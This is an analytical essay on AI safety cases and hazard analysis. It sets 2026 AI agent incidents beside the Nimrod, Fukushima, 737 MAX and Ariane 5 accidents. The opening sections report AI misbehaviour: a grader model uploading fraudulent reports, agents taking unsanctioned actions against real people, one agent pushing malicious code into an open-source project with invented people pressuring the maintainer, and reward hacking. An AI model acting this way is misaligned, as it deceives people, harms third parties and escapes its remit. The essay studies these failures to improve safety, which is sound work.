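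The hospital case contradicts the oversight assumption that an automated grader will mark down bad behaviour. If the grader instead rewards an answer that a model obtained improperly, training can make the behaviour more common. In the most recent case, from 6 October, the misbehaving model was itself a grader, and it tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. OpenAI says it has improved its grading, cut off access to the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all such traffic.

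### AISI's deliberately open test

In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

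In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer who had to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. This was much faster than at Anthropic or OpenAI, even though AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran.

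AISI knew that internet access carried a risk but had judged it acceptable with earlier models. It admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had not foreseen that agents would use the access to target real people. It had also not instructed them against doing so, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. The first unsanctioned action came four days after OpenAI's public disclosure about Hugging Face. That left AISI little time to redesign its test but enough to pause it, as Anthropic had done with a test on 23 July.

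AISI attributes the agents' behaviour to their persistence, the difficulty of the task and, in some runs, an error in the instructions that made the task appear impossible without going beyond the intended scope. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI will now require a specific justification for internet access and monitor evaluations in real time. It has also dropped the assumption that a model will stay within its remit, writing that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries."

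### Which kind of assumption failed

The four main cases sort fairly neatly by the assumption that did most of the damage:

| Case | What the organisation assumed | How long before it knew | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's biological filters | The filters covered outside contractors | About 11 months | Safeguard absent |
| Anthropic's cyber tests | The test machines had no internet access | Up to 7 months | Safeguard absent |
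| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Existing controls would contain the agents | 9 days from the breach, with signs since May | Hazard underrated |
| AISI's cyber test | Open internet access was an acceptable risk | 3 days | Hazard underrated |

Neither kind makes up a majority of these cases. Many of OpenAI's other disclosures probably belong with the underrated hazards, since the company had studied reward hacking for about a decade. If so, underrated hazards are the most common kind. The cases of absent safeguards lasted longest, perhaps because a safeguard that isn't running doesn't raise alerts.

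None of the main cases came purely from a hazard that nobody had listed, though this depends on how detailed the list is. OpenAI had listed unauthorised network activity, but not agents that pass on what they learn to other agents. AISI had considered the risks of internet access in general, but not an agent that would deceive a stranger to get its code approved. Both organisations underrated the hazard partly because these details were missing. None of the three organisations seems to have treated an unsolvable task as a hazard either, though it contributed to the incidents at all three. A faulty exercise would normally only waste a tester's time, but it led capable and persistent models to look for a solution elsewhere.

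The way people search may also explain the small number of unlisted hazards. Someone who suspects that a filter was off or a machine was online can check, but there is no obvious place to start looking for a hazard that nobody has imagined. In its largest scan, Anthropic looked for the type of incident it already knew about, and it had started looking for that type because OpenAI had just reported one.

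The cases are also a poor guide to how often assumptions fail in ordinary use. Anthropic found four incidents in about 481 million transcripts, while nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's figure includes a huge number of transcripts in which the model had no opportunity to do anything similar. AISI's comes from one challenge with open internet access and no filters, and some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

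The absence of a catastrophe also does not show that catastrophes are very unlikely. There are about 25 incidents, counting OpenAI's 19 cases. If each independently had a one-in-twenty chance of being catastrophic, there would still be more than a one-in-four chance that none of the 25 was. The limited damage does support the developers' narrower point that the models were trying to finish a task, not to cause harm.

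All of these organisations chose what to publish. OpenAI's disclosure framework is voluntary, and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company calling its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Outside researchers first revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, reportedly making more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI had decided not to disclose this because it resembled cases it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. A developer that has published nothing may have had fewer incidents, searched less or kept quiet. METR's database, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, relies mostly on public reporting and carries a warning that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

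## Accidents in other industries where the hazard analysis was incomplete

After an accident in an older industry, outsiders depend less on what the company chooses to publish, because official investigators have often read the hazard assessments and internal calculations and compared them with what happened. Their reports on accidents involving a British military aircraft, a Japanese nuclear plant, two Boeing airliners and a European rocket show what engineers had assumed and known beforehand. In each case, someone had already considered the hazard or a similar one.

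### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had escaped into a bay containing a pipe that could reach 400 degrees. The crew could not get to the bay, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

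*The Nimrod Review* (2009) is the report of Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. According to its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturers introduced the design flaws in three stages, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, and the safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, was the best opportunity to find them.

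BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These figures overlap, since hazard H73, the risk of a fire caused by the hot pipe, was in both groups. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ signed the work off without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team then went through the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader later said it should have graded an explosion in the bay higher than "improbable".

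The people who flew and maintained the aircraft might have objected, but they had no part in writing the safety case. Very few of them even knew it existed, according to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

Haddon-Cave found that the people producing the safety case widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. There was evidence against this assumption. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that people had come to regard as normal. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which according to the review should have been a "wake up call".

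Thirty years of flying was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If the chance of such a fire somewhere in the fleet had been 2% a year (an invented figure), there would still have been a 55% chance of getting through 30 years without one. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling, and the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, so the relevant record was about 12 years long when BAE began the safety case. At the same 2% rate, the chance of 12 years without a fire would have been 78%. The fleet was also getting older and flying more missions, so even those 12 years were an imperfect guide to the future.

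The review concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the accident. It says that the safety case "missed the key dangers", but the hazard log did include the danger that led to the accident. Nobody properly assessed that hazard, so listing more hazards would not have helped.

Haddon-Cave criticised the general use of military safety cases to argue that equipment was safe, when they should have been used to examine how it might be unsafe. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", but still considers them "invaluable" when used properly. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson is more sceptical of the method itself.

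### Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan's east coast caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant lost electrical power and cooling, and several reactors melted down.

The operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, TEPCO, designed it in the 1960s for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that a tsunami from Chile had reached in 1960 at a port 50 kilometres to the south. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) explains that TEPCO's method relied mainly on historical records, which showed no large earthquake in the stretch of ocean trench facing the plant. TEPCO treated this gap as a reason to expect no such earthquake there.

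The most important records covered only a few hundred years, whereas international practice was to consider events that might happen once in 10,000 years. An earthquake that strikes on average once in 1,000 years has about a 67% chance of being absent from a 400-year record. A record with no such earthquake was therefore likely even if the trench was dangerous.

In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers issued a standard method for simulating tsunamis. TEPCO applied it and raised its estimate of the tsunami height at the Fukushima plant to 5.7 metres, then to 6.1 metres in 2009. It raised the seawater pumps, or at least their motors, to match. But the earthquakes that the method specified for simulation did not include any in the trench facing Fukushima.

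In 2008 TEPCO used the same method with a different assumption. A government earthquake research body had proposed that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could happen anywhere along the trench, so TEPCO modelled the source of a destructive 1896 tsunami as if it were off Fukushima. The model produced a tsunami height of up to 15.7 metres. The main buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground only 10 metres high. In 2011 the tsunami was 13.1 metres high and the floodwater reached 15.5 metres.

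The match is less exact than it looks, because the 15.7 metres applied to the southern end of the site, while the estimate for the seafront by reactors 1 to 4 was at most 9.3 metres. TEPCO had also assumed a much smaller earthquake than the one that struck. But the calculation showed water flooding the ground where the reactor buildings stood, which the company's accepted estimates had ruled out. Changing one assumption about where earthquakes happen had raised the result by about ten metres.

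TEPCO did not act on the result before the accident. It asked the Society of Civil Engineers to review which earthquakes the method should include, and set up an internal working group in August 2010. Its reasons for waiting were that there was no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima, other Japanese institutions had not adopted the assumption, and the evidence about a large tsunami in the year 869 needed more study. These were fair reasons to doubt the estimate, but they did not show that the plant was safe, which a safety case requires the developer to prove. TEPCO instead waited for proof of the danger and took no interim precautions while it investigated.

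The regulator did not press TEPCO either. It knew the company had revised its estimates using the standard method, but it never formally reviewed the revisions. The IAEA blames the underestimate mainly on reliance on recent history, and partly on the lack of rules requiring a full reassessment. The Japanese parliament's commission, NAIIC, was harsher, calling the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen.

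TEPCO had also tried a probabilistic method in 2006, and estimated the chance of a tsunami above 10 metres at between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year. If that were right, the chance of one in the five years to 2011 would have been at most one in 20,000. The calculation much more likely rested on a wrong model of the earthquakes. To its credit, TEPCO treated the exercise as a trial of the method and not as an estimate of the real frequency.

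The same tsunami hit the Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres to the north. Its operator, Tohoku Electric, had started with an equally poor estimate but built on higher ground:

| | Fukushima Daiichi | Onagawa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First design estimate | 3.1 m (1966) | 2–3 m (1970) |
| Simulation for a later reactor | – | 9.1 m (1987) |
| Standard method, 2002 | 5.7 m | 13.6 m |
| Trial calculation, 2008 | Up to 15.7 m | – |
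| Tsunami height, 2011 | 13.1 m | 13.8 m |
| Ground level of the main buildings | 10 m (reactors 1–4) | 14.8 m |

Tohoku Electric's tsunami estimate for its Onagawa plant rose by more than ten metres over about 30 years but never exceeded the height of the ground, so the site could stay dry even if the estimate was badly wrong. *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant*, by company engineers Sasagawa and Hirata (2012), reports that some facilities were damaged but all the reactors shut down safely. An IAEA mission called the plant "remarkably undamaged". According to Fox News' *Nuke plant near Fukushima largely undamaged, nuclear experts say* (2012), the plant had experienced stronger shaking than Fukushima Daiichi, and the inspectors credited its safety margins.

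The comparison makes Onagawa look slightly better than it should. Its coast has V-shaped inlets that amplify tsunamis, and the region had a history of very large ones, so Tohoku Electric had more reason to build high. TEPCO had chosen lower ground at Fukushima mainly because it made pumping cooling water cheaper. Even at Onagawa, the tsunami stopped only about a metre below the main ground level, and nobody in 1970 could have known that the margin would be enough.

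### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157.

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which the wing met the air, but MCAS acted if just one showed too steep an angle. On both flights, one sensor gave a false high reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, more than 20 times in about the last six minutes of the Lion Air flight.

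Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to relieve the forces on their controls, and follow the procedure they had memorised for a runaway stabiliser. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

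To test the assumption that pilots could respond to the hazard, Boeing made the stabiliser move in a simulator as MCAS would move it. But it did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would have set off other alerts. On the accident flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and other alerts showed that speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The pilots had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first, a much harder task than the one Boeing had tested.

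The classification determined how much protection the design needed. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an aviation safety requirement that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. If Boeing had assumed that pilots might fail to respond in time, it would have been hard to justify letting a single sensor activate MCAS.

In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, which meant letting it move the stabiliser further. The NTSB reports that pilots evaluated the hazard again in a simulator after this change and left its classification as it was. The reassessment was inadequate because it kept the old assumption about pilots and still did not include the sensor failure.

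There had been earlier warnings about this kind of assumption. In 1996 a team at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, found that the number of alerts after a major failure could make it hard for crews to identify the cause. In a joint study in 2002, the FAA and industry said that methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory". Boeing's assumptions were nevertheless consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to require other manufacturers to check for the same problem.

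After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to recognise a false sensor reading and reminded them to use the existing procedure. This still relied on crews to respond correctly. The Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the switches that turn off the stabiliser's motor, and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling back on the controls. The flight data suggest that someone turned the motor back on shortly before the crash.

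### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after launch on 4 June 1996. Nobody died. The inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to a number that was too large for the space reserved for it.

Ariane 5's guidance units used software from Ariane 4, an earlier rocket. One part of it converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767 (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*). Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error in such conversions. They protected four but left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the computer. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

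On Ariane 4, the horizontal value stayed within its limit. Ariane 5 followed a different path, and its horizontal speed built up five times faster, so the value exceeded the limit and the guidance unit shut itself down. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read an error message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engines hard to one side.

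The software that failed served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that the ground crew could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped late. Ariane 5 had no such requirement, but its engineers kept the feature, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

Much of the evidence needed to find the error was available. The project partners knew the planned flight path but had agreed to leave it out of the specification for the guidance units. A ground test using that path was feasible and would have revealed the problem. The engineers had originally planned to use real guidance units in their full simulations of the flight, but in 1992 they decided to use a software substitute, partly because they considered the units already fully tested.

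The board accepted that the arguments for using a substitute were technically valid, but thought it risky to treat equipment as proven because it had passed its own tests or had worked on Ariane 4. It also noted that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption about the variables from outside reviewers, though no one had intended this. It recommended that the project team identify all the implicit assumptions in its flight software and check them against the limits of the equipment.

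### Unknown hazards and discounted ones

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish true unknowns from threats that people know about but consider incredible or ignore for some other reason. Most of what went wrong in these four cases belongs to the second group, which I'll call discounted hazards. BAE had an entry for the fire, TEPCO had calculated a flood, Boeing had assessed unwanted activation of MCAS, and the Ariane engineers had analysed the variable that overflowed.

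Fukushima also involved at least one true unknown. The earthquake sent out several sets of waves, and at Fukushima Daiichi some of them arrived almost together and reinforced one another. The IAEA says nobody had realised this could happen. At Fukushima Daini, another TEPCO plant nearby, the waves did not combine, and the tsunami was four metres lower.

How to classify the 737 MAX accidents depends on how precisely one describes the hazard. Boeing had discounted an unwanted nose-down movement, but it seems not to have considered that movement together with several misleading alerts. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and AISI are hard to classify for the same reason, since both organizations had listed the general hazard but not the details that made it dangerous.

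Missing a hazard and misrating one require different remedies. Another workshop to list the Nimrod's hazards would probably have produced hazard H73 again. Instead, someone needed to check why the team had rated it "Tolerable".

When people discounted a hazard in these cases, they usually relied on experience that did not fully apply. The Nimrod had flown safely for decades, but with different equipment for much of that time. TEPCO's records covered only a few centuries, which was too short. Boeing applied general assumptions about pilots to a new system, and the Ariane engineers relied on the flight path of another rocket. Past experience is often the best evidence available, but a safety case that uses it should state what must stay the same for the experience to remain relevant, and someone should check whether it has.

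Hindsight makes discounting a hazard look worse than it is. Engineers have to dismiss most of the hazards they consider, or they would never build anything. The Ariane board noted that the review process had successfully dealt with thousands of problems. If a team dismisses 1,000 hazards and is right 99.9% of the time, there is a 63% chance that it has wrongly dismissed at least one. After an accident, investigators concentrate on that one. In a large organisation, somebody has usually raised a concern about almost everything, so finding an old warning doesn't prove that the people in charge were careless.

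Some of these decisions were more defensible at the time than others. It was reasonable to doubt TEPCO's 2008 estimate, but signing off a safety case without reading it would have been plainly wrong even if the aircraft had never caught fire.

### What a set of accidents can't show

I chose these cases because something went wrong in them, and Barrett and colleagues chose CrowdStrike and Knight Capital for the same reason. Such cases show that a mistaken assumption can cause a disaster, but not how often it does. To estimate that, we would also need to know how many systems with equally poor hazard analysis never had an accident.

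In his review of the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave listed a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases in general, including excessive length, outsourcing and a lack of input from operators. If these faults were common, many aircraft with bad safety cases must have flown without disaster. Suppose that 90% of aircraft lost through technical failures had a poor safety case, but so did 80% of the aircraft that were not lost. Learning that an aircraft had a poor safety case would then multiply the odds of such a loss by only about 1.1. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have collected the real ones. If they were accurate, the faults would be poor predictors of an accident, though they may still be worth fixing.

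The inquiries' findings about causes are better supported than this kind of comparison. Investigators reproduced the Ariane failure in a simulation using the real flight path, so there is little doubt about its cause. The evidence for organisational causes such as budget cuts is weaker, because those cuts also affected many aircraft that did not crash.

These industries also have good safety records overall. Haddon-Cave describes major accidents of the Nimrod type as "mercifully, rare". Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, the step of checking that a system meets its safety requirements. They trace all such failures to the earlier work of setting those requirements, including hazard analysis.

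When an industry has almost eliminated one cause of accidents, the remaining accidents must have other causes, even if there are very few of them, so this finding doesn't mean that aviation is bad at hazard analysis. It does suggest that once engineers are very good at checking a system against its requirements, further improvements have to come mainly from better requirements.

### What carries over to AI

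Bloomfield and Rushby say that verification failures no longer cause aircraft accidents. AI developers have not reached that stage. In two of the four main AI cases from 2026, a safeguard was absent, which is closer to a verification failure than to a missing hazard. An AI developer that copied only aviation's concern with missing hazards would neglect this more basic problem.

Bloomfield and Rushby worked on safety-critical systems for decades and were among the first to propose structured safety cases. They think much of the traditional process is relevant to AI, especially the parts they consider most important, difficult and failure-prone: hazard analysis, checking that the safety requirements deal with the hazards, and building the overall case. In 2024 they found that even "Guaranteed Safe AI", a research proposal aimed at quantitative safety guarantees, explicitly covered only three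 of the eight steps they describe, and none of those parts.

Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that safety is a property of a whole system in its setting, not of a component. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it does not certify software separately from the aircraft it will run on. Ariane's guidance software shows why, since it worked on one rocket but caused the loss of another. The problem is worse for a general-purpose AI model, because its developer doesn't know all the settings where people will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building applications must do much of the hazard analysis themselves. The model's developer can help by stating what it assumed about use, so that others can see when those assumptions no longer hold.

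The 737 MAX is particularly relevant to safety cases that rely on a person to step in. If the coding company's 200 trials each presented only one problem, with no deadline and no misleading warnings, they would be open to the same criticism as Boeing's simulator tests. AI developers may have a harder task than Boeing, because pilots are trained for emergencies and most people who use AI models are not.

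The value of a safety margin is harder to transfer to AI. Nuclear engineers can define a "design basis event", such as the largest credible tsunami, and build to withstand it. Bloomfield and Rushby say it may be difficult to list enough of these events for AI systems to achieve adequate coverage. It is also unclear what the AI equivalent of building on higher ground would be. A plant's height above the water is easy to measure, but a model that scores ten points below a danger threshold on a proxy task may still be close to causing real harm.

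AI developers also have to allow for dangers that can adapt to their precautions. Unlike a tsunami, a human attacker might search for the weakest point in a system's defences, and so might a capable model with a harmful aim. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend analysing safety and security together, partly because an attack on a system can also cause the system to harm others.

Engineers in older industries usually understand their systems in much more detail than AI developers do. Once the Ariane board had found the faulty conversion, it could explain the failure step by step and recommend a precise correction. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that developers don't understand learned models in this detail. After an AI incident, a developer may know what the model did without knowing why, or whether retraining has removed the cause.

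AI also changes faster. TEPCO had almost three years to act on its 2008 calculation, and the earthquake hazard did not grow in that time. Google, by contrast, expected its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro to last only about four months.

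## Methods for finding hazards and doubts that the authors missed

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step between them. Anyone who questioned the "Tolerable" rating of the Nimrod's hazard H73, for example, would have been raising a defeater. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers write each defeater into the safety case beside the part it challenges, and someone must then address it.

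The company whose engineers check a coding model's changes claims that the model can't get a serious fault past an experienced engineer. Its evidence is 200 trials in which engineers caught every fault. A reviewer might object that the engineers knew they were in a trial and read more carefully than they do at work. The company can refute this by repeating the trials during ordinary work and getting the same result. If the objection is right, the company has to revise the claim or change the system, for example by giving each engineer fewer changes to read. It can instead accept the objection as a residual doubt, but only if the doubt is minor and someone has assessed the risk of leaving it.

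The claim counts as unsupported until one of these things happens, and so does every claim above it. This rule stops a company from hiding an awkward unanswered question among many answered ones, but it also gives a team with a deadline a reason not to write the question down.

In eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein set out at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015, confidence in a claim grows as people remove reasons to doubt it. Reviewers report a tally, such as three doubts removed out of five identified. It isn't obvious that removing a doubt should raise confidence above where it stood before anyone thought of the doubt, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves the question open. The answer probably depends on whether the reviewer had already allowed for the doubt. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance that a claim is wrong at 10%, made up of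 1.5% for each of five specific doubts and 2.5% for anything nobody has named. Refuting all five lowers the total to about 2.7%. The tally is then five out of five, but all the remaining risk comes from doubts nobody has named.

Assurance 2.0 and eliminative argumentation can resolve only the doubts that someone raises, so both depend on who looks for them. When everyone misses a doubt, the claim stays marked as supported in Assurance 2.0, and eliminative argumentation leaves the doubt out of its count.

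The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. *Assessing confidence*, by a team from Arcadia Impact, recommends having other people look for reasons it should not. The case's writers first hold their own sessions, including "pre-mortems" in which they imagine that the case has failed and ask why. Colleagues who did not work on the case then look for flaws in it, followed by outsiders. One outside review of a missile defence system found a risk of inadvertent launch, and a participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' different mindset.

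The two sides' biases are meant to roughly cancel out. That is plausible when they disagree about the same facts, but cancelling biases doesn't help with a fact that neither side knows.

Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend counter-cases, like those the outside reviewers wrote about Google DeepMind's safety case, to protect against confirmation bias. A defeater challenges something already in the safety case, whereas a counter-case can start from an outcome the case never mentions. A counter-case is therefore better suited to finding a missing hazard, although its author still has to think of the outcome. Bloomfield and Rushby would also like to see alternative cases based on different values, which might count harms that the developer chose to leave out, such as engineers forgetting how to maintain their own system.

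### A checklist, and an attempt at numbers

The Arcadia team tried Assurance 2.0 on Goemans and colleagues' template for arguing that a model would not help people carry out cyberattacks. They drew up a checklist of 19 questions for finding defeaters, covering faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, completeness and cognitive biases.

The three questions on completeness direct the developer to interactions between the AI system and the infrastructure around it, side effects of improving one part of a system, and clashes between the assumptions of different safety cases. The entry on unknown unknowns is much weaker. Its question is whether the developer has acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable, and the sample response is to state the limits of the evidence and set up a monitoring plan. A developer could honestly answer yes without having found anything. The entry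 on people's tendency to rely on whatever comes easily to mind is the most likely to turn up a new hazard, because its sample response is to include at least one threat that nobody is discussing in the literature.

The team then tried to calculate confidence for a small part of the template, the claim that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring has to detect the attack within one day, staff have to update the safety case within the next five days, and the model has to go offline within one more day. Each of these three sub-claims has its own evidence and a side premise connecting that evidence to the sub-claim. Another premise connects the sub-claims to the conclusion, for seven components in all.

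If confidence in each of the argument's seven components is between 60% and 90%, as in this illustration, multiplying the figures gives about 17% confidence in the whole argument. Adding up the doubts instead gives more than 100%, which leaves no confidence at all. To reach 95% confidence in the whole, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component (0.993^7 is about 0.95). One component requires a forecast of whether executives would switch off a product that earns money, and it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure of that.

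Such calculations also give a lower result when a developer is more thorough. If a developer adds an explicit completeness claim and is 90% sure of it, the calculated confidence falls by a tenth, but it doesn't fall if the developer makes the same assumption without writing it down. Assurance 2.0 allows assessors to correct for this by hand, but the result then depends on their judgement again.

To get more reproducible probabilities, the team set up a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and gave each copy an expert role. The copies revised their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's own. For seven of the eight defeaters in the cyber template, the panel estimated a 62% to 73% chance that the doubt would hold up. It estimated a 19% chance for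 the eighth, the doubt that a model might scheme its way around further training.

Repeated runs gave similar answers, which the team considered an advantage. But 50 copies of one model may agree because they all make the same mistake. The panel also rated only the doubts that people had already listed, so its ratings did not cover doubts that people had missed.

The team concluded that such numbers are useful for comparing versions of an argument but not as an absolute measure of confidence. They thought a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators might be the most realistic goal, and that a credible search for defeaters needs outsiders. They also found a circularity in the template's reliance on monitoring to catch novel attacks. Nobody can be sure that monitoring will detect something unknown, so some doubt remains. Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk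 from that doubt, which means estimating the harm from an attack that nobody can describe.

### Keeping track of doubts

People can also raise a doubt and then lose track of it. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for documenting defeaters and turned those criteria into a form. The form has fields for what the doubt challenges, why it matters, who raised it and with what expertise, when and where it applies, and how people have responded.

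One sample card is about a drone that has to detect nearby aircraft. Its safety case assumed that combining several sensors would make detection more reliable. The card records that combining badly calibrated sensors can instead amplify the errors they share, and that the proposed fix isn't available on every airframe. The team found that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work," and this card is far more useful than those and many others.

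The cards should help most with hazards that people have discounted, because the cards have a field for why someone dismissed a doubt. A later reviewer can check whether that reason still applies, for example after an aircraft gets new refuelling equipment. The cards help less with hazards that nobody has noticed, though the expertise field may show that nobody with operating experience took part. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team documents many minor doubts to look thorough while leaving out the serious ones. They discuss only two case studies in detail and have not yet studied how other people use the cards.

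### A trial at an invented robotics company

A safety case can be well documented without anyone understanding it, particularly if an AI model wrote much of it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) want decision-makers to show that they can explain a case, challenge it and predict how it would change if an assumption changed. Decision-makers would also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. The team devised tests of this understanding but has not yet tried them on anyone.

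One team spent 12 weeks drafting a safety case for an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people and whose programmers want to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. In the positive account, the team checks whether the top-level claim would follow if the assumptions held and the evidence turned out as hoped. In the negative account, it collects reasons for doubt, called defeaters. These came from checking the logic, Google DeepMind's own safety case, a brainstorm, and the drafting itself. The team listed 18 defeaters in a table. Eleven concern an argument borrowed from Google DeepMind, that the model isn't capable enough to scheme successfully, which the team expects to drop from the next version.

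RobotCorp's top-level claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm from the agent over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. One open defeater, or unresolved doubt, is that nobody derived the 1 in 10,000 figure or assessed how confident they were in it. The team divided this figure to set its other targets, allowing half of it (1 in 20,000) for harm without human malice and half of that (1 in 40,000) for scheming. The division is correct, but these targets are as arbitrary as the original figure. The draft also allots the whole 1 in 40,000 to scheming that causes harm through the robots' code, which leaves nothing for harm to the company's other systems. Barrett and colleagues note that they have not yet set the split between the two.

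Another open defeater challenges the claim that RobotCorp has identified all the residual risks. Employees may change how they work as they get used to the agent, in ways nobody can foresee. Barrett and colleagues rate this doubt's severity as high and say that more evidence or better arguments can't resolve it. This leaves Assurance 2.0 with no good option, because nobody can refute the doubt, the company can't fix a problem it can't foresee, and the doubt is too severe to accept. The team avoids the difficulty for now by changing the decision. The draft supports spending money on more controls and evidence, but does not yet support deploying the agent.

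The team found some of the most interesting gaps by comparing its draft with guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority on employees who abuse their access. The draft had not considered that the agent might influence employees, make a malicious employee more skilled, or help an outsider get into company systems. RobotCorp had left human malice to a separate safety case, which made it easy to overlook harm that a person and an agent cause together. The draft had a rule for assigning such cases to one branch or the other, but nobody had tested it.

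Borrowing a list from another field takes little effort. The insider guidance was written with other incidents in mind, so its list probably has gaps too, but different ones.

### Starting from control, or from the whole system

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues, focuses on unsafe control actions, whereas many hazard analyses begin with components that can fail, such as a pump or a sensor. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system, the commands they give, and the feedback they receive. For each command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe. Finally, they look for reasons each unsafe action might happen, such as a controller's false belief about the state of the system.

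For the coding company, one command is the engineer's approval of a change:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | An urgent repair waits for approval while the payment system is down |
| Someone gives it when it is harmful | A tired engineer approves a faulty change without reading it |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | An engineer approves a change before another change that it depends on |
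| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Permission for emergency changes continues after the emergency |

No component has to break in any of these examples. The procedure leads analysts almost automatically to the tired engineer, whom the company's threat model left out, and to the delayed repair, a hazard that the safeguard itself creates. If they also treat the AI model as a controller, with "delete a file" among its commands, they also find the outage in which it deletes files that the payment system needs.

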